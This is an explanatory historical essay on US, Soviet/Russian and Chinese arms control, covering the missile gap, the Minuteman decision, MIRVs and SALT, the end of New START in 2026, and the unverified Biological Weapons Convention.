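*Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter released in 2011, compares the forecasts with the number of launchers that later analysis established. The table adds figures from a May 1961 CIA paper, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, and from the September 1961 intelligence estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, which the State Department later published.

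| Estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers | For 1961 | For mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960, most agencies | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| September 1961, most agencies | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | 91 |

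Much of the error was an honest mistake. Analysts saw the Soviets repeatedly testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, and assumed they would deploy it widely. The SS-6 was reliable but enormous, and its supercooled fuel could not stay in the missile for long. Soviet leaders had apparently decided around 1958 to field only a few and wait for a smaller successor. Nobody in Washington knew this, and the CIA's forecast for mid-1961 was nearly forty times too high. In February 1960, the Air Force's forecast for mid-1961 was within the range that other agencies accepted.

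The agencies' estimates differed more for later years, and the differences matched the agencies' interests. The Air Force, which would operate America's ICBMs, gave the highest estimates. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest, and these were closest to the truth. The August 1960 estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter describe as supporting the short-term interests of the individual services.

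CIA analysts estimated from what American contractors told them that a force of 500 missiles could require as many as half a million construction workers, but they found no trace of such an effort in the Soviet Union. Air Force officers replied that the missiles must be in places nobody had photographed. This was hard to refute because the U-2 spy plane had covered only part of the country. In April 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph some of the others, and the flights over Soviet territory stopped, six months before the presidential election.

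The Corona satellite returned its first usable photographs that August, but analysts needed another year of coverage to settle the question. In spring 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them the gap was a hoax. By September, US intelligence had good coverage of more than half of the areas where deployment was most likely, and most agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force still estimated about 50, partly because it saw Soviet foreign policy as aggressive.

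### The 1960 election

John F. Kennedy, the Democratic candidate, said on television in October 1960 that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. *Of myths and missiles*, by Day, shows that CIA director Allen Dulles had briefed him on Soviet missiles on 23 July, although Kennedy is commonly excused on the grounds that he had not seen the intelligence. The briefing is unlikely to have proved him wrong, since nine days later the CIA was still forecasting 150 Soviet launchers by mid-1961. When Kennedy asked how the United States compared, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department. Day concludes that Kennedy could legitimately take the Air Force's side while the uncertainty lasted.

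Thielmann is harder on Kennedy, noting that he preferred the Air Force's numbers to those he heard from Eisenhower's officials, and that the Air Force and the Democrats each gained from a frightening estimate. The government found it hard to respond because, according to the National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment*, it could not publish its U-2 evidence without revealing what its spy planes could do. The evidence would not have ended the argument anyway, because the photographs suggested a small Soviet force but did not prove it.

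Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* finding within three or four weeks of taking office that the gap favored the United States. He remembered about 6,000 American strategic warheads against about 300 Soviet ones. Most of the American warheads were bombs for aircraft. The ICBM comparison was less settled than he implied, because the intelligence estimate in June 1961 was still 50 to 100 Soviet launchers. The Soviets actually had four, and the United States had 42.

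The administration gave the public a full correction only in October 1961, in a speech by McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric. According to Reeves in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, Kennedy edited the speech line by line because he feared that the Soviet Union might believe the United States was as weak as he had said during the campaign.

### How the United States settled on 1,000 Minutemen

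Within days of the September estimate, McNamara sent the White House his missile plan, the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*. He proposed 900 Minutemen in silos by mid-1967 and 1,000 a year later, while the Air Force wanted 2,300 by 1967. He still assumed 25 to 50 Soviet launchers. McNamara argued that the larger force would add very little. In his middle case for 1967, either force would destroy 79% of the floor space in the Soviet Union's 170 largest cities after absorbing a Soviet attack. He also rejected building a force that could disarm the Soviet Union, partly because it might provoke an arms race.

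Most of the White House reviewers thought that the planned force was larger than military needs could justify, according to *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*. The reviewers used McNamara's own reasoning to argue that if missiles beyond 1,000 added little, some of the first 1,000 might also add little. They also asked whether the build-up would lead Moscow to build more. But they warned that even McNamara's plan would require a major effort to change a widespread belief that security depended on ever more missiles.

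Carl Kaysen, then a White House aide on national security, later said in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he and his colleagues thought 500 or 600 missiles would be enough. He said the political reasons for the higher figure were what Kennedy and other Democrats had said during the campaign and what the Air Force was demanding.

The number of Minutemen was still undecided two years later, when the government had approved 950 and planned 1,200. Budget director Kermit Gordon, in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* (1963), used McNamara's own calculations to argue for a slower build-up. McNamara's test was whether US forces, after a Soviet first strike, could still kill 30% of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. The projected results for mid-1969 were as follows.

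| Minutemen | Killed, expected case | Industry destroyed, expected case | Killed, pessimistic case | Industry destroyed, pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 57% | 17% | 30% |
| 950 | 69% | 82% | 29% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 87% | 30% | 51% |
| 1,200 | 71% | 89% | 32% | 53% |

In the expected case, bombers, submarines and other missiles could pass the test without any Minutemen. In the pessimistic case, the force needed almost exactly 1,000 Minutemen to pass, so a cautious planner could defend the number the government eventually chose. But the thresholds were somewhat arbitrary, as Kaysen pointed out, and McNamara had planned for 1,000 well before these calculations. The test also left out the missiles' second purpose, to destroy Soviet weapons before the Soviets could fire them. Another 1963 paper, published by the State Department, concluded that the increase from 950 to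 1,200 was worthwhile for that reason.

Gordon listed the objections he expected, including the difficulty of persuading Congress and the public to accept the first military budget without a further build-up of strategic forces.

Honest uncertainty explains the forecasts of 1960 better than it explains the decision to build so many American missiles, because by the time Kennedy decided on McNamara's plan, officials knew roughly how few ICBMs the Soviets had. They still had to guess how many the Soviets would have at the end of the decade, and a high guess was reasonable. The Soviet Union had about 900 launchers in 1968, according to the Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016). The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) complained that people remembered only the missile gap, and argued that the United States had underestimated Soviet deployments for far longer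 than it had overestimated them. The Soviets may have built so many because the Americans had, as Kennedy's reviewers feared, but nobody knows what they would have done if the United States had built 500 Minutemen.

The Air Force's demands made 1,000 missiles look restrained, and Kennedy's campaign made a lower number awkward. Eisenhower, who could not run again, had resisted a force of 600 when intelligence suggested a greater Soviet threat. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap and faced another election, planned a larger force even though the estimated threat had shrunk. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Minuteman was also much cheaper than earlier missiles. Kaysen himself, recalling the staff argument 25 years after he lost it, called it a genuine intellectual dispute. Analysis seems to have defeated the Air Force's demand for 2,300, while electoral politics and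 the Air Force together helped keep the total well above 500.

### Why several warheads reward striking first

A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV) lets one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. MIRVs were originally attractive because they could overwhelm anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences, which would have to shoot down every warhead separately.

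The multiple-warhead missile also changes the outcome of a first strike. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and a warhead aimed at a silo has a 70% chance of destroying the missile inside. If each missile carries one warhead, a country that fires all its missiles destroys about 700 of its enemy's and has none left, while the enemy still has about 300.

If every missile carries three warheads, the attacker can aim two at each silo, using 2,000 warheads on 667 missiles. Each silo has a 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% chance of surviving, so the victim keeps about 90 missiles with 270 warheads. The attacker still has 333 missiles with 999 warheads.

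If a missile carries *m* warheads, each aimed at a different silo with a probability *p* of destroying it, the missile destroys *m* × *p* enemy missiles on average. The attacker uses fewer missiles than it destroys when *m* × *p* is greater than 1. Accuracy therefore matters as much as the number of warheads. Three warheads with a 30% chance each destroy only 0.9 missiles on average.

A nuclear attack would still not be sensible, because the victim's 270 warheads could destroy most of the attacker's cities, and real countries also have missiles on submarines. But in a crisis, each side knows that its missiles are far more useful if it fires first, and that the other side knows this too.

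### The attempt at a ban

The United States first flight-tested MIRVs in August 1968. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that month delayed negotiations, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) did not open until November 1969. By then the Americans had been testing for more than a year and the Soviets had not begun.

In April 1970 the US Senate voted 72 to 6 for a nonbinding resolution urging President Nixon to propose that the United States and the Soviet Union suspend further deployment of strategic weapons. A week later the negotiators met in Vienna for a round of talks that lasted until August. The first MIRVed Minuteman missiles entered service during that round, in June.

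The US proposal would have banned the testing and deployment of MIRVs, with on-site inspection. The Soviet proposal would have banned production and deployment but allowed testing, with no inspectors. Each proposal favored the side that made it. The US test ban would have stopped the Soviets from developing a weapon that the Americans had nearly finished, while letting the United States keep producing it. The Soviet proposal would have prevented the United States from deploying its MIRVs while the Soviets caught up through testing.

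A US government paper from May 1972, *Special SALT BriefNotes*, blames Moscow for the failure to ban MIRVs. It argues that the United States had tried to limit the activities that were easiest to verify, while the Soviets had proposed a production limit that nobody could check without the inspections they refused. The paper defended the agreement Nixon had just signed, and other accounts cast doubt on how much he wanted a ban. Kieninger, in *Diverting the Arms Race*, describes a bureaucratic battle in which State Department officials supported a ban and the White House and the Pentagon opposed it. In his account, Nixon and Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, wanted MIRVs to restore American nuclear superiority. *Nixon and Arms Control*, published by the University of Virginia Press, also records that the two men had rejected a complete ban on testing and deployment.

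Rivalry explains this refusal better than elections do. According to the same government paper, MIRV was the only strategic programme the United States had under way while Soviet forces were growing. Giving it up would have meant halting American strategic development while the Soviet build-up continued. Voters do not seem to have demanded the weapon, and the Senate's 72 to 6 vote for a halt gave Nixon some political cover to stop.

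### SALT I and the Soviet response

The agreements of May 1972, known together as SALT I, did not cover MIRVs. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* explains that the ABM Treaty allowed each country only two defended sites, with 100 interceptors at each. That removed much of the original reason for MIRVs. A separate five-year agreement froze the number of missile launchers. The Soviet Union could keep 1,618 ICBMs to America's 1,054, and 62 missile submarines to America's 44. According to a Defense Department history, the American lead in warheads, accuracy and MIRV technology made up for the difference.

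That lead was temporary. Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger misjudged how quickly the Soviets could develop their own MIRVs. The Soviets began testing them in 1973 and had them in service by 1975. Soviet missiles were larger and could each carry more warheads, so the agreement that had looked balanced in 1972 began to favour Moscow. Kissinger spent much of 1973 and 1974 seeking Soviet concessions on MIRVs, while domestic opposition grew to détente, his policy of easing tensions with Moscow.

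With launchers frozen and warheads unlimited, both countries added warheads. In 1969 the United States had 1,710 long-range missiles on land and at sea, which could hit about as many separate targets. By the late 1970s it had about the same number of missiles, but 550 Minutemen carried three warheads each and 496 submarine missiles carried about ten each, so the force could hit some 7,000 targets. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had 818 MIRVed ICBMs carrying more than 5,000 warheads. The SS-18s, the largest of these missiles, together carried about three warheads for every Minuteman silo. In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters he wished he had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more carefully in 1969 and 1970.

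### Could anyone have verified a ban?

A ban would have been easiest to check before August 1968. Each country could watch the other's missile tests from a distance with radar, much as both could detect the atmospheric nuclear explosions that a 1963 treaty had banned without requiring inspectors. No military would rely on a MIRV it had never flight-tested, so a country that saw no tests could be fairly sure that its rival had no usable MIRV.

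By mid-1970 only the Americans could still have verified a ban by watching for tests. The United States had already tested its multiple-warhead missile, so the Soviets would have needed to confirm that it was not in American silos. Satellite images could show the number of silos but not how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone. The 1979 SALT II agreement dealt with this problem by counting every missile of a type tested with MIRVs as if it carried them. A ban on the same principle would have required the United States to give up its newest Minuteman, and the Soviets might have struggled to tell that missile from the older model once it was underground.

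The Soviets may not have needed to be certain that the United States wasn't cheating. If the United States had secretly kept 50 missiles with three warheads each, the 150 warheads would have destroyed about 105 of well over 1,000 Soviet silos at the 70% rate used above. Threatening the whole Soviet force would have taken hundreds of these missiles, and a programme that large would have been hard to hide from Congress and the American press. A halt to testing would also have made it harder for either side to improve its accuracy.

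A ban was probably verifiable enough in 1970, at some risk to the Soviets, but it is much less clear that they wanted one. They had asked to keep the right to test, which makes sense mainly for a country that intends to have the weapon. A better American offer might have shown whether they would give up that right in exchange, but Nixon and Kissinger expected to stay ahead and never made one.

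## The end of US and Russian nuclear limits, 1999 to 2026

SALT I had not limited warheads, but from 1991 Washington and Moscow signed agreements that limited deployed warheads too. The last of these, the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START), expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. By then the US Senate had rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests, and the United States had left two other arms control treaties. Governments had already agreed on the text of each of these treaties, so a remedy was available.

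### The two-thirds rule and the test ban

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of voting senators to approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 can block one. Presidents can sometimes avoid the rule by calling a deal an executive agreement. Nixon did this with the SALT I launcher freeze, which went to both houses of Congress.

In 1996 President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear test explosions. The Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48 on 13 October 1999. The treaty needed 66 votes to pass, but it would have failed under simple majority rule too. Bower (2008) says the vote was considered the worst foreign policy defeat of Clinton's presidency.

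Opponents doubted that anyone could detect very small or muffled explosions, and they worried that the United States might one day need tests to keep ageing warheads reliable. These were serious objections, but technical doubts alone would not normally divide senators so neatly by party. Every Democrat who voted supported the treaty, compared with only 7% of the Republicans who voted.

In February 2026 US officials accused China of having held a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), an international monitoring network detected two tiny seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. They were far below 500 tonnes of TNT, the size at which the network can identify a nuclear explosion, so its data could not establish the cause. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for on-site inspections to settle such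 disputes, but only once it enters into force. A US vote in favour would not have been enough to bring it into force, because China and several other states have not ratified it either.

### Why doves pay more for arms control

Democratic presidents such as Clinton have generally had more trouble than Republican presidents getting arms control treaties ratified. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) explains this with a formal model and four case studies. The "ratification premium" consists of the extra concessions that a president seen as a dove must make to win the Senate's approval, usually military spending that the treaty does not limit.

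In the model, a country spends a share *m* of its resources on its military and its rival spends a share *r*. A politician values the result at

(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *r*)

The first part is what remains for everything else. The second is the country's share of whatever the two states are competing over, and *g* is how much the politician cares about that share. Hawks have a high *g* and doves a low one.

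Suppose that both countries spend 20%, and a treaty would cut both to 10%. If the rival cheats, it keeps spending 20%. With invented values of *g*, the formula gives these results:

| | No treaty | Both cut | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk (*g* = 0.8) | 1.200 | 1.300 | 1.167 |
| Dove (*g* = 0.45) | 1.025 | 1.125 | 1.050 |

A hawkish president gains from the treaty if the rival complies but loses if the rival cheats, so a hawk who has seen the intelligence and still signs must expect the rival to comply. A dove gains either way, so senators cannot judge from a dove's signature whether the treaty is safe.

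Senators then look to a colleague who knows the subject, often a hawk on a defence committee, who can demand concessions in return for an endorsement. Other senators can learn from the endorsement even if everyone knows that the president made concessions to get it, because a hawkish specialist would demand much more to endorse an unsafe treaty than a safe one, and they can see what the president conceded.

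Nixon gave up little to win support for SALT I. The military chiefs wanted a new submarine and bomber in return for supporting it, but Kissinger later said the administration had been determined to build them anyway. Carter had cancelled the same bomber and talked of eliminating nuclear weapons. He needed the endorsement of Sam Nunn, a hawkish Democrat, for the SALT II treaty of 1979. Nunn wanted the defence budget to grow by at least 4 to 5% a year after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3%. Carter resisted for months, then agreed to about 4% that December. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and he withdrew the treaty from the Senate.

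The second pair of cases came after the Cold War. The Senate approved George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty of 2002 with no votes against. Barack Obama's New START had similar terms but passed by only 71 to 26 in December 2010, with support from about a third of the Republicans who voted. To win those votes, Obama agreed to a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal. The Republicans he courted included Bob Corker, who voted for the treaty, and Jon Kyl, who bargained for more money and then voted against it.

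The two-thirds rule mattered more in 2010 than in 1999, because Democratic votes alone would have been enough to approve New START by a simple majority. The modernisation has outlasted the treaty, and the United States is still replacing its land-based missiles, missile submarines and bombers. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the new land-based missile, Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81% over its original cost. The government would have replaced some of these weapons anyway as they aged, so only part of the modernisation spending was a concession to win ratification.

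Four treaties are a small sample, and Soviet behaviour did more than Carter's reputation to prevent the ratification of SALT II. Still, the comparison shows one way that party politics makes restraint harder without much involvement from voters. Kreps and colleagues cite a poll from just before the New START vote in which 83% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the treaty. They also point out that a senator who distrusts Russia is hard to distinguish from one who wants to deny the other party's president a victory, because both vote the same way.

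### Leaving the ABM and INF treaties

Joining a treaty requires the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, but presidents have left treaties without a vote. In 2002 George W. Bush took the United States out of the 1972 ABM Treaty, which limited defences against ballistic missiles. He based the decision on the need for protection from states such as North Korea and Iran, not on a Russian violation. Russian leaders feared that American interceptors might eventually stop the missiles that survived a US first strike. In 2018 Vladimir Putin unveiled a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a hypersonic glide weapon, which he presented as an answer to US missile defence. American officials now want a new treaty to cover those weapons.

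Russian conduct played a much larger part in the end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia for years of testing and then deploying a banned cruise missile. Russia denied the accusation. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, could build as many such missiles as it liked. A US government that valued the treaty more might have stayed in and kept pressing Russia to comply, but it would have been observing a ban that it believed Russia was breaking.

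Both countries have since used that freedom. The United States has sent the Philippines launchers that the treaty would have banned, and has also sent them to Japan for exercises. Russia has fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, with conventional warheads at Ukraine, and has deployed the missile to Belarus.

### What New START limited and how it ended

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning warheads ready for use on long-range weapons. Each could have up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and up to 800 launchers and bombers including those not in use. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage or tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges.

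The two governments exchanged data on their forces twice a year, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which satellites could not do in 1970, when the two sides discussed banning multiple warheads. In the last exchanges, the two countries declared a total of 2,893 deployed warheads, 207 below their combined limit, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026).

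Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. In 2022, after launching its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let American inspectors return, and in January 2023 the US government declared Russia in breach of the treaty. Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month, accusing the United States of not complying. Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits, but it stopped sharing data, and the United States then withheld most of its own.

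The loss of data has made the arsenals harder to judge. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russia had about 1,596 warheads on long-range missiles in January 2026, slightly above the treaty's limit. Russia may have exceeded the limit before the treaty expired, or the estimate may be a few per cent too high. Data exchanges and inspections would once have helped to settle the question.

New START's terms ruled out another formal extension. The treaty lasted ten years and allowed a renewal of up to five, which the two countries used in 2021 (*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, 2026). On 22 September 2025, Putin proposed that both sides informally keep to the main limits for one more year. Trump called this a good idea, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington had sent no formal answer by the day before the treaty expired. The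 next day, Trump instead called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty."

Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of New START, told senators that month that the informal freeze would serve US interests. She warned that Russia could quickly add warheads to its existing missiles, leaving the United States to deal with Russian and Chinese build-ups at the same time. But the offer covered only the main numerical limits, so accepting it would not by itself have brought the inspectors back.

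The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said on 11 February that Russia would stay within the expired treaty's limits as long as the United States did. Axios reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed a six-month understanding, but a senior State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said on 17 February that he knew of no such agreement.

### The three-party problem

Trump's officials wanted a treaty that dealt with China as well as Russia. Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026 show why this is difficult:

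| | Deployed warheads | Usable warheads, including stored | Total, including retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |

The deployed figures are broader than New START's count. They include bombs and missiles stored at bomber bases, and about 100 to 120 American tactical bombs in Europe.

Two rivals can agree to have equal forces, but three cannot each have as many weapons as the other two combined. If the United States, Russia and China have *A*, *R* and *C* warheads, the United States would want *A* to be at least *R* + *C*, and Russia would want *R* to be at least *A* + *C*. Adding these conditions gives 0 ≥ 2*C*, which is true only if China has no warheads.

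If Russia kept 1,550 deployed warheads and China deployed 1,000, an American government that wanted to match their combined total would need 2,550. Russia would then face an American force about 65% larger than its own, and China would face one more than two and a half times as large as its own. Each might build more in response, even though the United States had only meant to match the two combined.

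A country that only wants to be able to retaliate does not have to match its rivals warhead for warhead, as long as enough of its own weapons would survive an attack. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, argues in *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) that the US force is already more than sufficient against any and all adversaries. But American planners have also wanted to be able to destroy enemy missiles before launch. If they aim two warheads at every loaded silo, the United States needs 200 more warheads for every 100 silos that China loads, and the US Defense Department says China has already loaded more than 100.

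The American case for including China rests mainly on the expected growth of its arsenal. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said in February that China was on course for more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. In November Trump predicted that China would catch up with the United States within ten years (McLaughlin, 2026, *They'll Catch Us Within 10 Years*). A treaty with Russia alone would hold the United States to a limit designed for one large rival while a second built up its arsenal. DiNanno also objected that New START left out tactical weapons, of which Russia has about 1,800 and the United States about 200. Washington has not been consistent about including China, though. Trump said in January that he would make a deal with Russia without the Chinese.

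China's government says that the countries with the largest arsenals have a "special and primary" responsibility to cut first. This argument has some force, since even 1,000 Chinese warheads would be only about a quarter of either the US or the Russian stockpile, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). A low limit for all three countries would require huge cuts by the United States and Russia, while a high one would seem to invite China to build up to it. Inspections would also be riskier for China, because a small force depends more on keeping the locations of its weapons secret.

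China says it keeps only the minimum force it needs and would never use nuclear weapons first. It has suggested that all five permanent members of the UN Security Council make the same promise, but critics say this would be unenforceable. American officials doubt China's assurances because it is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country and discloses little about it. The two countries held talks on nuclear risks in November 2023, but China later suspended them over US arms sales to Taiwan.

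Russia blames the United States for the treaty's end. In July its envoy to the UN in Geneva told a state news agency that Washington had wanted to keep the option of using its reserve warheads (Sputnik, *New START Not Extended Due to US Push to Maintain Nuclear Capability*, 2026). DiNanno had indeed said that the United States could draw on them if the president ordered it. Russia did offer a freeze and got no formal answer, but it had also ended the inspections that would have made a freeze easier to trust. Russian officials have argued that any wider talks should include Britain and France, whose warheads could also reach Russia.

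Liu, in *China and Russia accuse US of raising risk of nuclear war*, reports that the two governments condemned Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system, and promised to respond to threats jointly. A defence that could stop only a few dozen missiles would matter more to China than to Russia, because China would have fewer missiles left after an American first strike. The joint promise strengthens the argument in Washington for preparing to fight both countries at once.

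### Rivalry, elections and violations

Rivalry best explains why the United States let New START's limits lapse in 2026. DiNanno's two priorities for a new agreement were to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and to address China's growing arsenal. Elections explain much less, because Trump could not run for president again and an informal freeze needed no Senate vote. Had he wanted a formal treaty, Kreps and colleagues' findings suggest that a Republican president would have given up relatively little to get it. Public opinion was not an obstacle either, since the Arms Control Association cites polling in which majorities of both parties wanted to cap and reduce nuclear arsenals.

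Russia's conduct made the limits less valuable and easier to abandon. By 2026 the United States had not inspected Russian nuclear forces for nearly six years, for most of that time because Russia refused to allow it. This breach grew out of the war in Ukraine, so it is hard to separate from rivalry. Electoral pressure is an unlikely cause, since Putin faces no competitive elections.

American elections may even have prolonged New START. The first Trump administration spent 2020 trying to bring China into the talks and left office without renewing the treaty. Joe Biden agreed to the full five-year extension within two weeks of becoming president.

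Domestic politics had more influence on the test ban. Russia and China had both signed it, and Senate Republicans blocked its ratification, though partly because they distrusted foreign governments. The ABM Treaty fits neither explanation well. Bush withdrew from it mainly to defend against much weaker states, when relations with Moscow were fairly good. Great-power rivalry was more a result of that decision than its cause.

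### The Shenzhen declaration of November 2026

Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times published their joint statement as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Only the last of its four points concerns nuclear weapons. In it, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The US text was identical apart from Xi's title, according to the newsletter Sinocism (2026).

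The sentence about nuclear war comes from Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. China, Russia and the United States had already repeated it, with Britain and France, in the White House's *Joint Statement of the Leaders of the Five Nuclear-Weapon States* (2022). Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine seven weeks later.

The promise of a three-way dialogue is newer, because China had resisted three-way arms control talks since 2020. But the declaration sets no date for the dialogue, sets no limit on any weapon, and does not mention inspections or a treaty. Trump told reporters that Xi and Putin had agreed to the idea of limiting nuclear weapons, which goes beyond anything in the text. Putin said the statement set no ambitious goals and nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

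China can take part in such a dialogue without giving up its position on numbers, so the first results are likely to be modest. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that China, Russia and the United States agree to warn one another before missile tests. Russia already has such agreements with the other two, and China voluntarily warned the United States before test-firing missiles into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. China could also set up a round-the-clock crisis centre like those in Washington and Moscow.

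A more ambitious proposal in the same analysis might ease the three-party problem by limiting missiles and bombers instead of warheads. All three countries could promise to deploy no more than 700, New START's old limit. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China would be unlikely to exceed that number even if it loaded every launcher it has. China could therefore accept the same limit as the others without cutting anything, and the United States would get a cap on China's build-up. Any of the three could still put more warheads on each missile, and without inspections the other two would struggle to find out.

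## The biological weapons ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons, but it has never had an international inspectorate to send to a site when one government suspects another of cheating. By contrast, the United States and Russia inspected each other's missiles under New START until 2020. The BWC came into force in 1975 and has 189 member states, which together spend about $2 million a year on it.

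In Article I, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Article II requires them to destroy any stocks or turn them to peaceful use, and Article III forbids them to help anyone else get such weapons. The convention defines what is banned by purpose and has no list of organisms. Specialists call this the general purpose criterion, and CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that it covers even pathogens nobody has discovered yet. Because legality depends on purpose, though, a lawful flask of anthrax bacteria in a vaccine laboratory looks the same as an unlawful one in a weapons programme.

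### A treaty without verification

Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in the late 1960s. Its draft would have let the UN secretary-general investigate complaints that a country had used them, but negotiators dropped that provision. Countries that joined the treaty can complain only to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, as it did in the nuclear talks of the same period, and the United States did not insist on them. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons unilaterally in November 1969. His advisers thought them unreliable in battle and expected nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Washington therefore gave up little by signing a ban it could not verify, and the ban might discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

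Soviet leaders saw more value in these weapons. Around the time the convention came into force, they expanded their programme through Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories whose official business was drugs and vaccines. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Researchers were able to map where the victims had been only after the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) showed that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

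A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, and in January 1991 American and British experts visited four of the network's institutes. Their hosts denied everything and restricted what they could see, but the visitors still saw test chambers and production equipment that the official explanations did not justify. They left convinced that the Soviet Union had a weapons programme, but without proof that would have settled the matter publicly. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, and Russia agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States. But Russia kept its military biological laboratories closed, and the visits soon stopped. Russian teams had toured American sites, including Pfizer plants, and those tours made US drug companies warier of inspections.

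### The protocol

By then the convention's members were considering whether they could verify compliance after all. A group of government experts identified 21 possible measures and reported in September 1993 that some of them would strengthen the convention, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). In 1995 a negotiating body called the Ad Hoc Group began work on a legally binding protocol. Its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, produced a full compromise text in March 2001.

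Under that text, governments would have declared their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories, their vaccine plants and some other sites that worked with dangerous organisms. A new international organisation would have visited a random selection of these sites for about two days each, with two weeks' notice, and the host would have decided how much the visitors saw. The organisation could also have visited sites to clear up doubts about a declaration. If a government accused another of cheating, inspectors could have investigated the suspected site with the approval of a majority of the organisation's executive council.

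On 25 July 2001 the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that his government would not accept the draft protocol, even with further revision. He argued that it would do little to catch or deter cheats and would put American biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk.

The worry about detection was reasonable. The text allowed for about 120 visits a year worldwide. If governments had declared 1,000 sites, an invented but plausible number, each site would have had at most a 12% chance of a visit in any year. If visitors recognised illegal work half the time, the annual chance of detection would have been at most 6%. A government that cheated could also have used an undeclared site.

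Supporters replied that the protocol did not need to catch every violator. A 6% annual chance becomes about 46% over ten years, and a programme on the scale of Biopreparat would have had dozens of sites to explain. False declarations would also have given other governments something specific to challenge. They added that American negotiators had themselves pressed for some of the limits that weakened the visits.

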